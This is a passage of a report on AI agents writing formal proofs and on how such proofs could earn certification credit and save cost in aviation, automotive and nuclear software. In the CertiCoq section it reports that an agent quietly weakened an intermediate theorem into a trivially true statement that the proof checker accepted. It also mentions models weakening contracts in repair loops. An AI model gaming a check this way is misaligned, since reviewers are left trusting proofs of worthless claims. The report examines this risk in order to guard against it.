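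The proof has to cover the standard C functions as well as the library's own code. The machine model leaves out dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts, so the binary has to contain those functions.

The amount of proof text counted also depends on the tool. Rocq needs explicit proof steps or instructions for finding them, whereas the solver's reasoning in SPARK or Dafny leaves no text to count. And an agent has little reason to keep its proofs short. As Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now*, once a theorem states the right thing, it matters in principle only that a proof exists.

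At about 50 bytes each, 180 million lines take up 9 gigabytes, and Langley warns that complicated proofs can make a checker use vast amounts of memory. A gate that rechecks such proofs after every change therefore needs to split them into parts and reuse the results for unchanged parts.

### What the machine model leaves out

Proving properties of compiled code means users don't have to trust the compiler, as they do with secunet's proofs. They have to trust a formal description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program instead. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers this trusted part still huge and in need of separate validation.

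OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour as omissions from the model. If one thread frees a buffer while another is reading it, the program can crash even though the proof is valid for a single thread. If the program loads a different version of the C library when it starts, the proof covers code that isn't running. A memory fault can change an index after the program has checked it.

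The choice of processor matters even more to most users, because few servers and desktop computers use RISC-V. Compiling the same source for an x86 processor produces different instructions, which the proof doesn't cover. The C code might have an error that shows up only on x86, for example if it relies on behaviour that C leaves undefined. A project would therefore need new proofs for the processor it uses.

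Such proofs are becoming possible. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux process that runs an x86 program, including the standard C library. Leip notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V, so the trusted description is likely to be longer.

### A compiler proof in 96 hours

The third project proved a deeper property of a much smaller piece of software. CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. One of its stages gives a name to every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x) + 1)` becomes:

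```
let a = g(x) in
let b = a + 1 in
f(b)
```

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved this compiler stage correct. The theorem states that if a source program finishes with some value, the transformed program finishes with a matching one. For complete programs, any two functions count as matching, so the theorem guarantees the data a program returns but not the behaviour of a function it returns.

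Human experts had already proved a related stage of CertiCoq over several months, and the agent could read their detailed proof. The agent's first task was to complete 1,200 lines of a proof that a person had abandoned, but it stalled and kept repeating the same failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again and follow the structure of the experts' proof.

The second attempt succeeded in about 96 hours of elapsed time, measured from the record of changes to the files. This figure doesn't measure human work, because the agent often worked alone for hours and Paraskevopoulou supervised it between other tasks, without keeping a detailed log of the time. Comparing the agent's four days with the experts' several months isn't a fair measure of its speed either, because the experts had to invent the method as well as write the proof.

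The agent's proof is 47% longer than the earlier one:

| Part of the proof | Experts' proof, lines | Agent's proof, lines |
|---|---|---|
| The transformed program gives the same result | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new names doesn't matter | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The executable code follows its mathematical definition | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems about complete programs | 428 | 250 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

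Almost all of the extra length is in the first part. Some of it comes from real differences between the two stages, but Paraskevopoulou also considers the agent's proof wordier.

Human help was brief but important. The agent's first version of the main theorem was too weak to use in larger programs, and Paraskevopoulou pointed out what was missing. In the third part, conceptually the easiest, the agent copied the experts' proof and tried to repair the errors one by one. Paraskevopoulou eventually corrected two commands by hand. The agent had to recompile the file after every change. Rocq's interactive display, which lists what remains to be proved after each step, would probably have saved time.

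### A theorem that became too easy to prove

The agent's proof also leaves out programs that run forever, which the experts' proof covers. The experts' method gives each program a supply of fuel and uses one unit per step. A program runs forever if it runs out of fuel no matter how much it starts with. To prove that the transformation preserves this behaviour, the experts showed that whenever the source program runs out of fuel when started with f units, the transformed program also runs out when started with some amount that is at least f.

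This fails for the new stage because the transformed program can be faster. In Paraskevopoulou's example, a simple function call takes three steps before the transformation and two after. With two units of fuel, the source program runs out but the transformed program finishes. The agent found this counterexample but couldn't repair the method.

Before the problem was found, however, the agent had removed the words "at least f" from the theorem and set the fuel to zero. Every program given no fuel runs out immediately, so the new statement was true but worthless. Rocq accepted it, and the change was discovered only when the proof of the final theorem needed the original version. If no later theorem had needed that version, only a person reading the statement would have noticed the change.

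This is the same danger as a model weakening a contract in a repair loop, but it is harder to prevent because the agent has to be free to invent intermediate theorems, even if the project locks the final one. The final theorem protects against weak intermediate statements only if it covers everything the project needs, and here it covers only programs that finish.

### Specification and review now take a larger share

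In all three projects, writing proofs came to take much less work, but the rest of the work didn't shrink at the same rate. Langley recalls that seL4's developers spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and implementation. Suppose a project with the same proportions needs ten months of proof and one month of other work, and agents reduce the proof to half a month. The proof is finished 20 times faster, but the total falls from 11 months to 1.5, so the whole project is only about seven times faster. Two-thirds of the remaining time is spent on work that the agents didn't speed up. Agents can write code too, as they did at secunet, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

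Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells specification and modeling work, but the three projects support the argument. The secunet proofs succeeded despite the wrong FrodoKEM encoder and the swapped SSH fields, because the specifications didn't rule these mistakes out. Rocq also accepted the weakened compiler theorem, and the change was discovered only when a later proof needed the original statement.

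People can have a lot of text to review even if it is a tiny share of the total. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind project that proved security properties of the machine code behind the messaging service Signal. The project's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. At 100 lines an hour, reviewing those 26,000 lines would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Much of the processor description can be reused for other programs, so later projects should need less review.

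The cost of keeping the proofs valid is uncertain. A compiler update can change thousands of instructions in a binary even if the source code stays the same, and the agents may then have to redo much of the proof. Langley suggests that with enough automation, developers may not need to structure proofs so carefully to allow for later changes. That is plausible if new proofs cost a few euros each, as they might for a module like secunet's, but less so for a proof of 600,000 lines.

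### Why three successes are not a success rate

People usually write about projects that worked. Suppose ten teams each spend €10,000 on an agent-written proof and three succeed. A reader who sees only those three reports will expect to pay €10,000, but the average cost per success is about €33,000. Likewise, a count of 123 verified libraries doesn't give a success rate unless we also know how many were attempted. Secunet's collection is less affected by this problem, since Philipp reports that the agents completed every module they attempted. Benchmark acceptance rates count failures, but benchmark tasks are much smaller.

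The projects also had favourable conditions. Secunet's supervisor knew SPARK well enough to choose between designs and recognise a suspicious proof. Paraskevopoulou had helped write the proof used as the model. The OSS-Fuzz libraries came with entry points and a property that suits every program. A team without such experts or ready-made specifications could spend far more on supervision, or accept a worthless theorem without noticing.

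Two of the projects still produced proofs that would have been extraordinary achievements for a small team a few years earlier. But the effort behind a proof used to be some evidence of its quality. Keles observes that people assumed projects such as seL4 and CompCert had proved something substantial, because the work was so demanding and the researchers' reputations depended on it. An agent can now produce a long proof of a trivial statement, so readers need to know exactly which properties a project proved and what it assumed.

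A company that wants to estimate its own costs should choose several modules before it knows which will succeed. It should record the hours spent on specification, supervision and review separately, and include the token cost of abandoned attempts. Repeating the exercise after a compiler update and a change of requirements would give a first estimate of maintenance costs, which a one-time proof can't provide.

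## Obtaining certification credit for a checked program

A company that sells safety-critical software has to show an authority or an independent assessor how it verified the code. If they accept a proof in place of a required test or review, the company gets certification credit and can skip that work. Without credit, it has to pay for that work as well as the proof. A lot of money depends on getting credit, since *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes certification as the most expensive part of developing such software.

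### When an aviation project must qualify a tool

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has about 71 objectives. One is to show that the source code complies with its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effect would be minor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) also recognises two companion documents, DO-330 on tool qualification and DO-333 on formal methods.

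Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, says a project must qualify any tool it relies on to achieve an objective if it doesn't verify the tool's output. DO-178C has three criteria for such tools. The criterion a tool meets and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), where TQL-1 requires the most evidence and TQL-5 the least.

| Criterion | What could go wrong | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
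|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool inserts an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | The tool misses an error, and the project has also used its result to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | The tool misses an error, but the project has dropped only the check that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 3 applies to a tool that checks source code against a coding standard if the project claims credit only for that check. If an analyser proves that a program never divides by zero, and the project also uses this result to drop some of its robustness tests, criterion 2 applies because those tests were another chance to find the error. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* that DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, so a tool that replaces a whole layer needs stronger evidence.

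For TQL-5, the project mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs in the environment where engineers use it. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, more detail about its architecture, and verification that the tool meets its own requirements. If the supplier can't provide these, the project can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but can then claim credit only for the check the tool performs.

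A code generator whose output nobody verifies could insert an error, so for level A software it must be qualified to TQL-1. DO-330 is modelled on DO-178C, and TQL-1 requires evidence similar to that for flight software. A conventional generator can meet this standard, but there is no obvious way to write detailed requirements for a large language model and verify the model against them. If the project verifies all the generated code, the model needs no qualification and the checker needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, which are far easier to achieve.

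This works only for the objectives the checker covers. If the checker proves only the absence of run-time errors, people still have to check by review or testing that the code meets its low-level requirements. If they skip this because the model is usually right, they are relying on unverified output, and criterion 1 then applies to the model.

### Tool confidence under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, considers how a project uses a tool. The project first asks whether a malfunction could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If so, it estimates how likely it is that the development process would prevent or catch the malfunction's effects. The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

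| Could a malfunction affect the product? | Chance of preventing or catching the effects | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

Under ISO 26262, a TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For a TCL3 tool, at the two strictest of its four safety levels, the standard favours testing the tool or using one that its supplier developed to a safety standard. At the other two levels, it favours experience from earlier use or an assessment of the supplier's development process.

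Suppose a language model writes a braking routine, and a sound checker proves that the routine meets its complete contract. The checker is very likely to catch the model's mistakes, so the model can be TCL1. But if no later test would reveal a wrong acceptance, the checker is TCL3. As in aviation, the qualification effort then goes to the checker instead of the model. Thorough testing after the proof might reduce the evidence needed for the checker too, but the project would then save less testing.

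### Why qualification ignores false rejections

Under DO-178C's second and third criteria, the danger is that a tool fails to detect an error, which for a checker means a false acceptance. A false rejection only adds time and expense. In *CompCert*, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) make this point about Astrée, whose false alarms they describe as "on the safe side".

The most important qualification tests are programs that the checker must reject, such as ones with deliberate overflows, false contracts or an instruction to assume a false statement. A checker could pass all these tests and still reject a third of correct programs.

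Under DO-330, the user writes operational requirements for the tool and then verifies the tool against them. If the requirements include proving every valid array access, a false rejection violates them. A better requirement is that any program the checker reports as proved has the property.

A project also has to explain every proof obligation that stays unproved. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) describes a trial on helicopter sensor software at ESG, a German company. One function updated a status variable that was private to its source file, so the contract couldn't refer to it. The engineers added a copy for the contract to use and an assertion that the two are always equal, but the tool couldn't prove the assertion. Dordowsky compares an unproved obligation to a failed test, because DO-333 requires the project to explain the discrepancy. Other proofs timed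 out, and the engineers couldn't find out why before the study ended.

False rejections can therefore affect safety indirectly, since engineers who have to write hundreds of justifications may get some of them wrong.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333 allows proof to replace some reviews and tests, provided the project justifies the method's soundness and all its assumptions. This can be difficult because, according to a Dagstuhl seminar page, most practising engineers don't understand soundness well.

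| Usual activity | What a proof can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing requirements | Show that formal requirements are consistent and cover every case | Checking that they describe the right behaviour |
| Tracing requirements | Very little | Linking each contract to a higher-level requirement and to the code |
| Reviewing code against low-level requirements | Replace the review | Justifying assumptions and unproved obligations |
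| Unit testing the compiled code | Replace some of the tests | Showing that compilation preserves what was proved |
| Measuring test coverage | Make the measurement unnecessary for proved functions | Showing by other means that no requirement is missing and no code is superfluous |
| Testing on the target computer | Nothing | Running the software on the real hardware |

No proof can show that a formal specification expresses the intended requirement, so people have to review it. Writing the specification can help with that review. At ESG, writing specifications exposed two places where the code was correct but the written requirement was misleading or ambiguous.

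Coverage needs a new kind of argument. Engineers normally record which statements and decisions their tests have exercised, partly to find missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. A proof covers every input at once, so there are no test runs to measure. DO-333 instead asks the project to show that:

- the proof covers each requirement completely;
- the set of requirements is complete;
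- the code has no unintended data flows;
- the code has no dead or otherwise superfluous parts.

For example, the contract for ESG's status function has three cases: store the new status if it is "no command", store any other new status if the current one is idle, and otherwise keep the current status. The tool can prove that exactly one case applies to every input. But the engineers had omitted the list of variables that the function may change, because the tool couldn't prove it. Without that list, the contract also permits a version that overwrites an unrelated variable, so a certification project would need other evidence that this doesn't happen.

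Static analysis can supply some of the remaining evidence. *Obtaining DO-178C Certification Credits by Static Program Analysis* lists coding-rule violations, stack overflows, missed deadlines, run-time errors and data races among the problems static analysis can address.

Most verifiers analyse source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code. The trade publication Military Embedded Systems therefore points out that a SPARK proof needs more justification to count as evidence about the compiled program, particularly if it replaces unit tests.

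### Unit proofs at Airbus

Airbus had been using proof in this way for about a decade before DO-333 appeared. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that the company began integrating formal verification into its development process in 2001. For a critical program on the A380, Airbus replaced traditional unit tests with unit proofs.

In a unit test, an engineer runs a function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For a unit proof, the engineer writes the function's low-level requirements as a contract, and a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the code satisfies them for every permitted input. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) reports that complete sets of cases, like the three in ESG's contract, served as the test plan. Caveat also used a purpose-built memory model and, much like SPARK, allowed only limited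 aliasing.

Airbus received certification credit for this work. It had to change only the design and unit verification phases, and its engineers considered unit proof competitive with testing for certain kinds of program. Frama-C later replaced Caveat. Dassault Aviation has also used formal verification in place of some tests. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot report that the change was cost-effective for both companies because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated activities. Moy works for AdaCore and Ledinot for Dassault, so both have a stake in the method.

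These precedents apply only partly to generated code. Airbus engineers wrote the contracts as part of the design, so the proof checked the code against an independent statement of its purpose. If a model writes both the code and the contract, a certification authority could reasonably ask who checked the contract.

### CompCert in nuclear plants and aircraft

A project that relies on source-level proofs also needs a reason to trust its compiler. CompCert, the verified C compiler, provides one. By 2018, its proof had grown to 100,000 lines and taken six person-years.

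MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, uses CompCert to compile the control software of diesel engines that drive emergency generators in nuclear power plants. According to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, MTU qualified the compiler in 2017 under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear plant software, and under the general safety standard IEC 61508.

MTU had previously used a conventional compiler with optimisation switched off, because optimisation makes compiled code harder to trace to its source and can introduce errors. The proof made it acceptable to switch optimisation on. Kästner and colleagues used static analysers to calculate upper limits for both versions of the software:

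| Measure | Change with CompCert |
|---|---|
| Worst-case processor load | 28% lower |
| Worst-case time of the main control function | 41% lower |
| Worst-case stack use | About 40% lower |
| Size of the compiled code | Slightly smaller |

These figures compare optimised with unoptimised code, so they show how much speed a project may gain once an assessor accepts optimisation, not whether CompCert is faster than other optimising compilers.

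The proof alone wasn't enough to qualify CompCert. MTU's general policy also requires a structured development process, good experience with the tool and validation tests. The proof doesn't cover the preprocessor, parts of the parser, the assembler or the linker. MTU tested the preprocessor with a suite tailored to its coding rules and added a public test suite for the compiler. A translation validator called Valex compares the final program with CompCert's assembly code. CompCert's guarantee doesn't cover source code with undefined behaviour, so Astrée checks that there is none. MTU had to qualify Valex and Astrée too.

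The switch itself required little work on the application. MTU changed the C code in one place and rewrote some interrupt handling in assembly language, because CompCert didn't support a special feature of the old compiler.

Aviation took longer. Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues evaluated CompCert for Airbus's level A flight control software in 2011, but the first certification credit under DO-178C came only in 2026. The CompCert project announced on its website in March that the compiler had qualified for a new multi-function computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft. The project calls the qualification "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus.

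The credit concerns the step from source code to compiled code. According to AbsInt's announcement, published in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, proofs about the source can now replace certain tests of the compiled program, even with optimisation, including some tests of robustness and of compliance with low-level requirements. The announcement doesn't state how many tests the ATR project saved. A team that generates C code could combine a compiler like CompCert with a source-level verifier and claim credit that neither tool could justify alone.

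### Frozen versions and unreadable proofs

Qualification applies to one version of a tool in one environment. If either changes, the FAA expects the project to analyse the effects, and the project may have to verify or qualify the tool again. Verification tools change often. CompCert, for example, had five releases between July 2023 and February 2026, and each could have required such an analysis.

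A project will usually freeze the qualified version instead, which means doing without new features and bug fixes. With MTU's old compiler, each newly discovered bug required an evaluation and sometimes changes to the code. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could pay the supplier to check whether newly found bugs also affected it, or pay to qualify a newer version. MTU found neither option satisfactory.

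In checker-gated generation, if the checker verifies everything the project relies on, only the checker has to stay frozen, and the project can switch to a better language model at any time. Newer models may write for newer versions of the checker, though, so the frozen version could accept a smaller share of their programs.

Proof size is another obstacle. Nobody can review the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote about open-source libraries, so an assessor has to rely on the proof checker and read only the theorem, its definitions and its assumptions. Shankar and colleagues judge a safety argument by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find flaws in its individual steps. By that standard, a very long proof is acceptable if a qualified tool checks it and the theorem is short enough to read.

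NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes an attempt to make such checking easier to qualify. Projects had rarely qualified formal methods tools, so from 2014 to 2016 Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa tried two approaches for Kind 2, a model checker that proves properties of system models. First they produced a qualification package for Kind 2. Then they made Kind 2 issue a certificate for each result, which a separate checker confirmed, so that only the checker would need qualification. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues conclude in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that the second approach is feasible.

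The certificate checker is much simpler than Kind 2, so qualifying it takes less work, and developers can improve Kind 2 without repeating the qualification. But the project must generate and check a certificate for every result. A small checker still needs careful verification, as the 13 bugs in the Linux proof checker show. Shankar and colleagues note that projects can spread the work of establishing a tool's soundness over its many uses.

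### No authority has settled the status of AI-written code

DO-178C's objectives apply whether a person or a machine wrote the code, so a project could in principle certify AI-written software under the existing rules. But as of early December 2026, none of EASA, the FAA, SAE or the automotive standards bodies had settled what evidence such code needs.

A 2026 paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization suggests that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. Under its proposal, an organisation that relies on an output without such verification should qualify the tool according to the risk.

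EASA's description of its approach favours checker-gated generation, but it isn't a detailed rule for software. The words "fully" and "independently" also leave room for disagreement. A proof that a program has no run-time errors verifies only part of its behaviour, and a complete proof may not count as independent if the model that wrote the program also wrote the contract.

EASA's other work mostly concerns AI systems that operate in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI to a later extension. EASA accepted comments on the third issue of its AI concept paper until August 2026.

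In the United States, a 2024 FAA roadmap recommends treating AI as a tool and working within existing safety requirements, but it covers AI in aircraft and their operation. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) sets policy for the agency's own use. In *BWB and AI* (2026), the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft design produced with AI. The consultancy expects the FAA to treat AI output as ordinary design data that must meet the existing requirements.

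New standards may help. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists two that were unfinished in June. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, planned to publish the first, ARP6983/ED-324, on AI in aeronautical systems, at the end of 2026. The second, ISO 22440, is on functional safety and AI, and its draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix is more relevant to code generators, but projects can't rely on it until ISO publishes the standard.

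An aviation project should therefore raise the question early, in the certification plan that DO-178C already requires. The plan can name the generator, the checker, the objectives each proof is meant to satisfy, and the people who will review the contracts. If the authority refuses the credit at that stage, the project can still budget for the tests.

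## Comparing the cost with review, testing and qualified code generators

Even with certification credit, a proof saves money only if the reviews and tests it replaces would have cost more than the proof and its specification. Without a proof, most projects would have people review and test the code, and some would use a qualified generator, which translates a model of the software into source code that nobody has to review.

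### A break-even formula

Five quantities determine whether checker-gated generation is cheaper than conventional verification of a software unit, such as one function. The values here are illustrative:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v | Cost of verifying the unit conventionally | 40 hours |
| s | Cost of writing and reviewing its formal specification | 6 hours |
| kg | Cost of k attempts to generate and prove the code, at g each | 1 hour |
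| f | Share of v that an accepted proof replaces | 0.5 or 0.2 |
| a | Acceptance rate, the share of units for which at least one attempt passes | Unknown |

The project pays s + kg for every unit. If the checker accepts the code, conventional work costing (1 − f)v remains. If no attempt passes, the project has to do all the conventional work. The average cost per unit is therefore

s + kg + a(1 − f)v + (1 − a)v = v + s + kg − afv.

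Without the gate, the unit costs v. Ignoring the cost of generating code without a gate, the gate wins when

afv > kg + s.

If an accepted proof replaces half of the conventional work, it saves 20 hours, and the break-even acceptance rate is 7/20, or 35%. If it replaces only a fifth, it saves 8 hours, and the break-even rate rises to 87.5%. If it replaces less than 17.5%, the gate takes more time than it saves even if it accepts every unit.

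The formula assumes that accepted and rejected units take equally long to verify conventionally, but checkers probably accept easy units more often. Suppose half of the units would take 20 hours and half 60, and the checker accepts only the easy ones. The average is still 40 hours, so with f = 0.5 the formula gives a saving of 10 hours per unit. The true saving is 5 hours, which is less than the 7 hours spent.

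If people also spend four hours diagnosing each rejected unit before giving up, the break-even acceptance rate at f = 0.5 rises from 35% to 46%. Training engineers and qualifying the checker take a fixed amount of time. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the gate saves 9 hours per unit, so a project that spends 1,800 hours on training and qualification needs 200 units to recover that time.

### Published costs of certified software

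*ESBMC* (2026), a survey about the verification tool of that name, puts productivity on level A aircraft software at 3 to 12 lines a day and the cost at about $100 a line. In marketing material for a static analyser, Synopsys puts the cost of certification under DO-178 at $25 to $100 a line. *Certified Control* (2021) reports over $1,000 a line for NASA's flight software, compared with perhaps $10 to $50 for conventional software.

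Verification accounts for much of the cost of critical software. Ansys, which sells SCADE, says in its handbook *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) that verification takes up to 80% of the development budget. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development, which would be 87.5% of the total.

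The table converts these figures for a unit of 50 lines. It assumes an hour costs $100, a working day has eight hours, and verification accounts for 80% of the cost of flight software and 50% of the cost of conventional software. The specification and the attempts still take 7 hours, and f is 0.5.

| Software | Published figure | Verification of 50 lines | Break-even acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
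| Aircraft, level A | 3–12 lines a day | 27–107 hours | 13–53% |
| Aircraft, level A | About $100 a line | 40 hours | 35% |
| Aircraft, level not stated | $25–100 a line | 10–40 hours | 35% at $100; impossible at $25 |
| NASA flight software | Over $1,000 a line | Over 400 hours | Under 4% |
| Conventional | $10–50 a line | 2.5–12.5 hours | Impossible |

The gate looks worthwhile for the most critical software but nowhere near worthwhile for ordinary software, where an accepted proof saves less than 7 hours. The inputs are rough, however. *please measure verification burden*, a LessWrong post, says that figures for human proof projects are mostly anecdotes with enormous margins of error, and recommends that researchers record the tokens, money or time that verification takes.

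An hour for the attempts is plausible for 50 lines, since agents have proved short programs for a few dollars each. The time needed for specifications is less certain. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), people took a median of 72 minutes to develop a memory-safety proof for one unit of C code. An AWS team earlier needed a month for 1,500 lines, or about five hours per 50 lines. Neither figure includes writing a functional specification, and this kind of check follows loops only up to a fixed limit, so the proofs would replace only a small part of v.

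A functional specification can take far more work. Dordowsky describes a function that tolerates two consecutive disagreements between two temperature sensors before it reports an error. The specification language could describe only one call at a time, so the engineers had to add an artificial variable to count the disagreements. A state machine would have been clearer, but they had no time to learn the additional language it required. For the numerical routine at Thales, contracts took ten times as long as tests, so the time the gate could have saved on unit testing alone wouldn't have made up for the time spent on the specification.

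However, DO-178C already requires detailed low-level requirements. If engineers write these as contracts from the start, as at Airbus, s includes only the extra effort of writing them formally.

### How much work proof has saved

Airbus hasn't published a figure for the savings from its unit proofs. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites industry surveys that report typical cost savings of 30–50%. If these percentages refer to verification, a 30% saving on 40 hours of conventional work is 12 hours. Since the specification and attempts take 7 hours, an accepted proof would have to replace 19 hours of that work, or nearly half, to save 12, even with an acceptance rate of 100%.

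Replacing unit testing with unit proof is possible but demanding, because Airbus still does integration testing and analyses the compiled code. Moy and Ledinot still report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, partly because maintenance is easier.

Whether a proof saves time overall can depend on maintenance. With f = 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 80%, the formula gives a saving of 6.4 hours for the first release, but the proof takes 7. If a later release would need another 20 hours of conventional verification and the specification hasn't changed, the proof saves 3.2 hours and the new attempts take one. The net saving over the two releases is 1.6 hours.

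Bernardi and colleagues report that Dassault also saves roughly one person-month on each release of its flight control software. They describe the proofs as a replacement for robustness tests, but according to Moy and Ledinot, Dassault had previously relied on manual analysis for this task, so this saving doesn't show how much testing a proof can replace.

The European railway project 4SECURail projected that formal methods would save 5.05 times what they cost. This projection covers formal methods in general rather than proofs of generated code. The equivalent ratio in the formula is afv/(s + kg), which is 2.3 for the illustrative values with f = 0.5 and an acceptance rate of 80%.

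### Human review and coverage testing

Conventional verification combines code review, tests and coverage measurement. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four well-chosen tests of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this.

The formula leaves out an economic advantage of testing, which is that it brings benefits sooner. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* points out that the first few tests often find bugs, whereas formal methods require specifications, training and sometimes new tools before they bring any benefit. Galois sells formal methods, so it has no incentive to exaggerate this delay. A project can shorten the delay by proving one unit at a time, since each finished proof is useful by itself.

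Proof may still find more faults for the same effort. King, Hammond and colleagues, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, compared the two on SHOLIS, a system that advises on helicopter operations from ships. A message that Ladkin (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, quotes ranks the project's activities by efficiency at finding faults:

1. Proofs about the specification
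2. System validation tests
3. Integration tests
4. Proofs about the code
5. Acceptance tests
6. Unit tests

Proofs about the code found faults more efficiently than the unit tests they would replace, but less efficiently than integration tests, which a project needs anyway. Checking the specification before any code existed was the most efficient. This ranking comes from one project that is more than 25 years old, and it partly reflects the order of the work, because later activities can't find faults that were already removed.

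Testing is also starting to take less work. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes a tool that uses a prover to generate low-level tests and generates new ones if the code changes. Engineers without a background in formal methods can review the tests. Bernardi and colleagues report that generating tests with model checkers could save Collins Aerospace hundreds of person-days on large avionics systems. *Alternative DO-178C Verification Workflow for Enhanced Productivity* (Dormoy and Dion, 2025) describes a similar approach to generating low-level tests for software developed with SCADE.

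If such tools cut v from 40 to 20 hours, the break-even acceptance rate at f = 0.5 doubles to 70%. A company should therefore compare the gate with the best testing process it could adopt, which may be much cheaper than its current one.

### SCADE's qualified generator

Engineers using SCADE draw the software as data-flow diagrams and state machines, and a generator called KCG translates the model into C. Ansys supplies the evidence a project needs to qualify KCG at TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification level. Users don't have to verify the generated source code if they don't modify it, according to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*.

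This moves the work to the model. Engineers still have to check the model against the higher-level requirements, simulate it and measure how much of it the simulations cover. They also have to test the compiled program on the target computer.

| | Checker-gated generation | Qualified generator |
|---|---|---|
| What people write | A formal specification | A complete model |
| What can fail | The checker may reject every attempt | The language may be unable to express the program |
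| Qualification effort | Mainly for the checker | For the generator, at the strictest level for level A software |
| Cost of another unit | Specification and attempts | Modelling and checking the model |
| After a change | New code and a new proof | New code from the changed model |

A report from ITEA, a European research programme, describes an Airbus comparison of two similar developments, in which generating 75% of the code automatically reduced the total cost to a third. If cost were proportional to the amount of code, the hand-written quarter would still cost 25% of the original total. That leaves about 8% for the generated three-quarters, a ninth of what it would have cost by hand. Such a large saving suggests that the projects differed in other ways too. ITEA had also funded work on a code generator, so its report may not be impartial.

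Philips Healthcare used a generator that also checks its models for problems such as deadlock. Bernardi and colleagues report three times the productivity and, in one subsystem, a quarter as many defects per line as in hand-written code. Both measures depend on the number of lines, so they would overstate the benefit if the generator produced longer code than a person would.

For control software that engineers already draw as diagrams, a qualified generator has a clear advantage, because the design is also the generator's input. Parsers, cryptography and communication protocols are harder to express in SCADE's language, so checker-gated generation is more useful there. To combine the methods, a language model could draft a SCADE model for KCG to translate, so nobody would need a proof about the C code. People would still have to verify the draft as carefully as a model written by an engineer.

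### Why few companies use proof

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who use program proofs and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten participants described cost relative to benefit as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Twenty-two said the criticality of the software was a key factor in deciding when proof is useful. This is consistent with the large differences between the break-even rates for flight software and ordinary software.

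Several of the other difficulties correspond to terms in the formula:

| Difficulty | Participants | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof requires a lot of expertise | 19 | More training and dearer specifications |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 | Dearer attempts |
| Results are hard to explain to non-experts | 15 | Possibly a smaller f, if an assessor isn't convinced |
| Proofs need maintenance | 12 | New costs after every change |
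| Proof is practical only with well-defined requirements | 11 | A larger s when requirements are vague |

These numbers are counts of people who mentioned a difficulty, so they don't measure how much it costs. Most participants were academics, and 17 of the 30 had developed tools they used, so companies that tried proof and gave up might describe the barriers differently.

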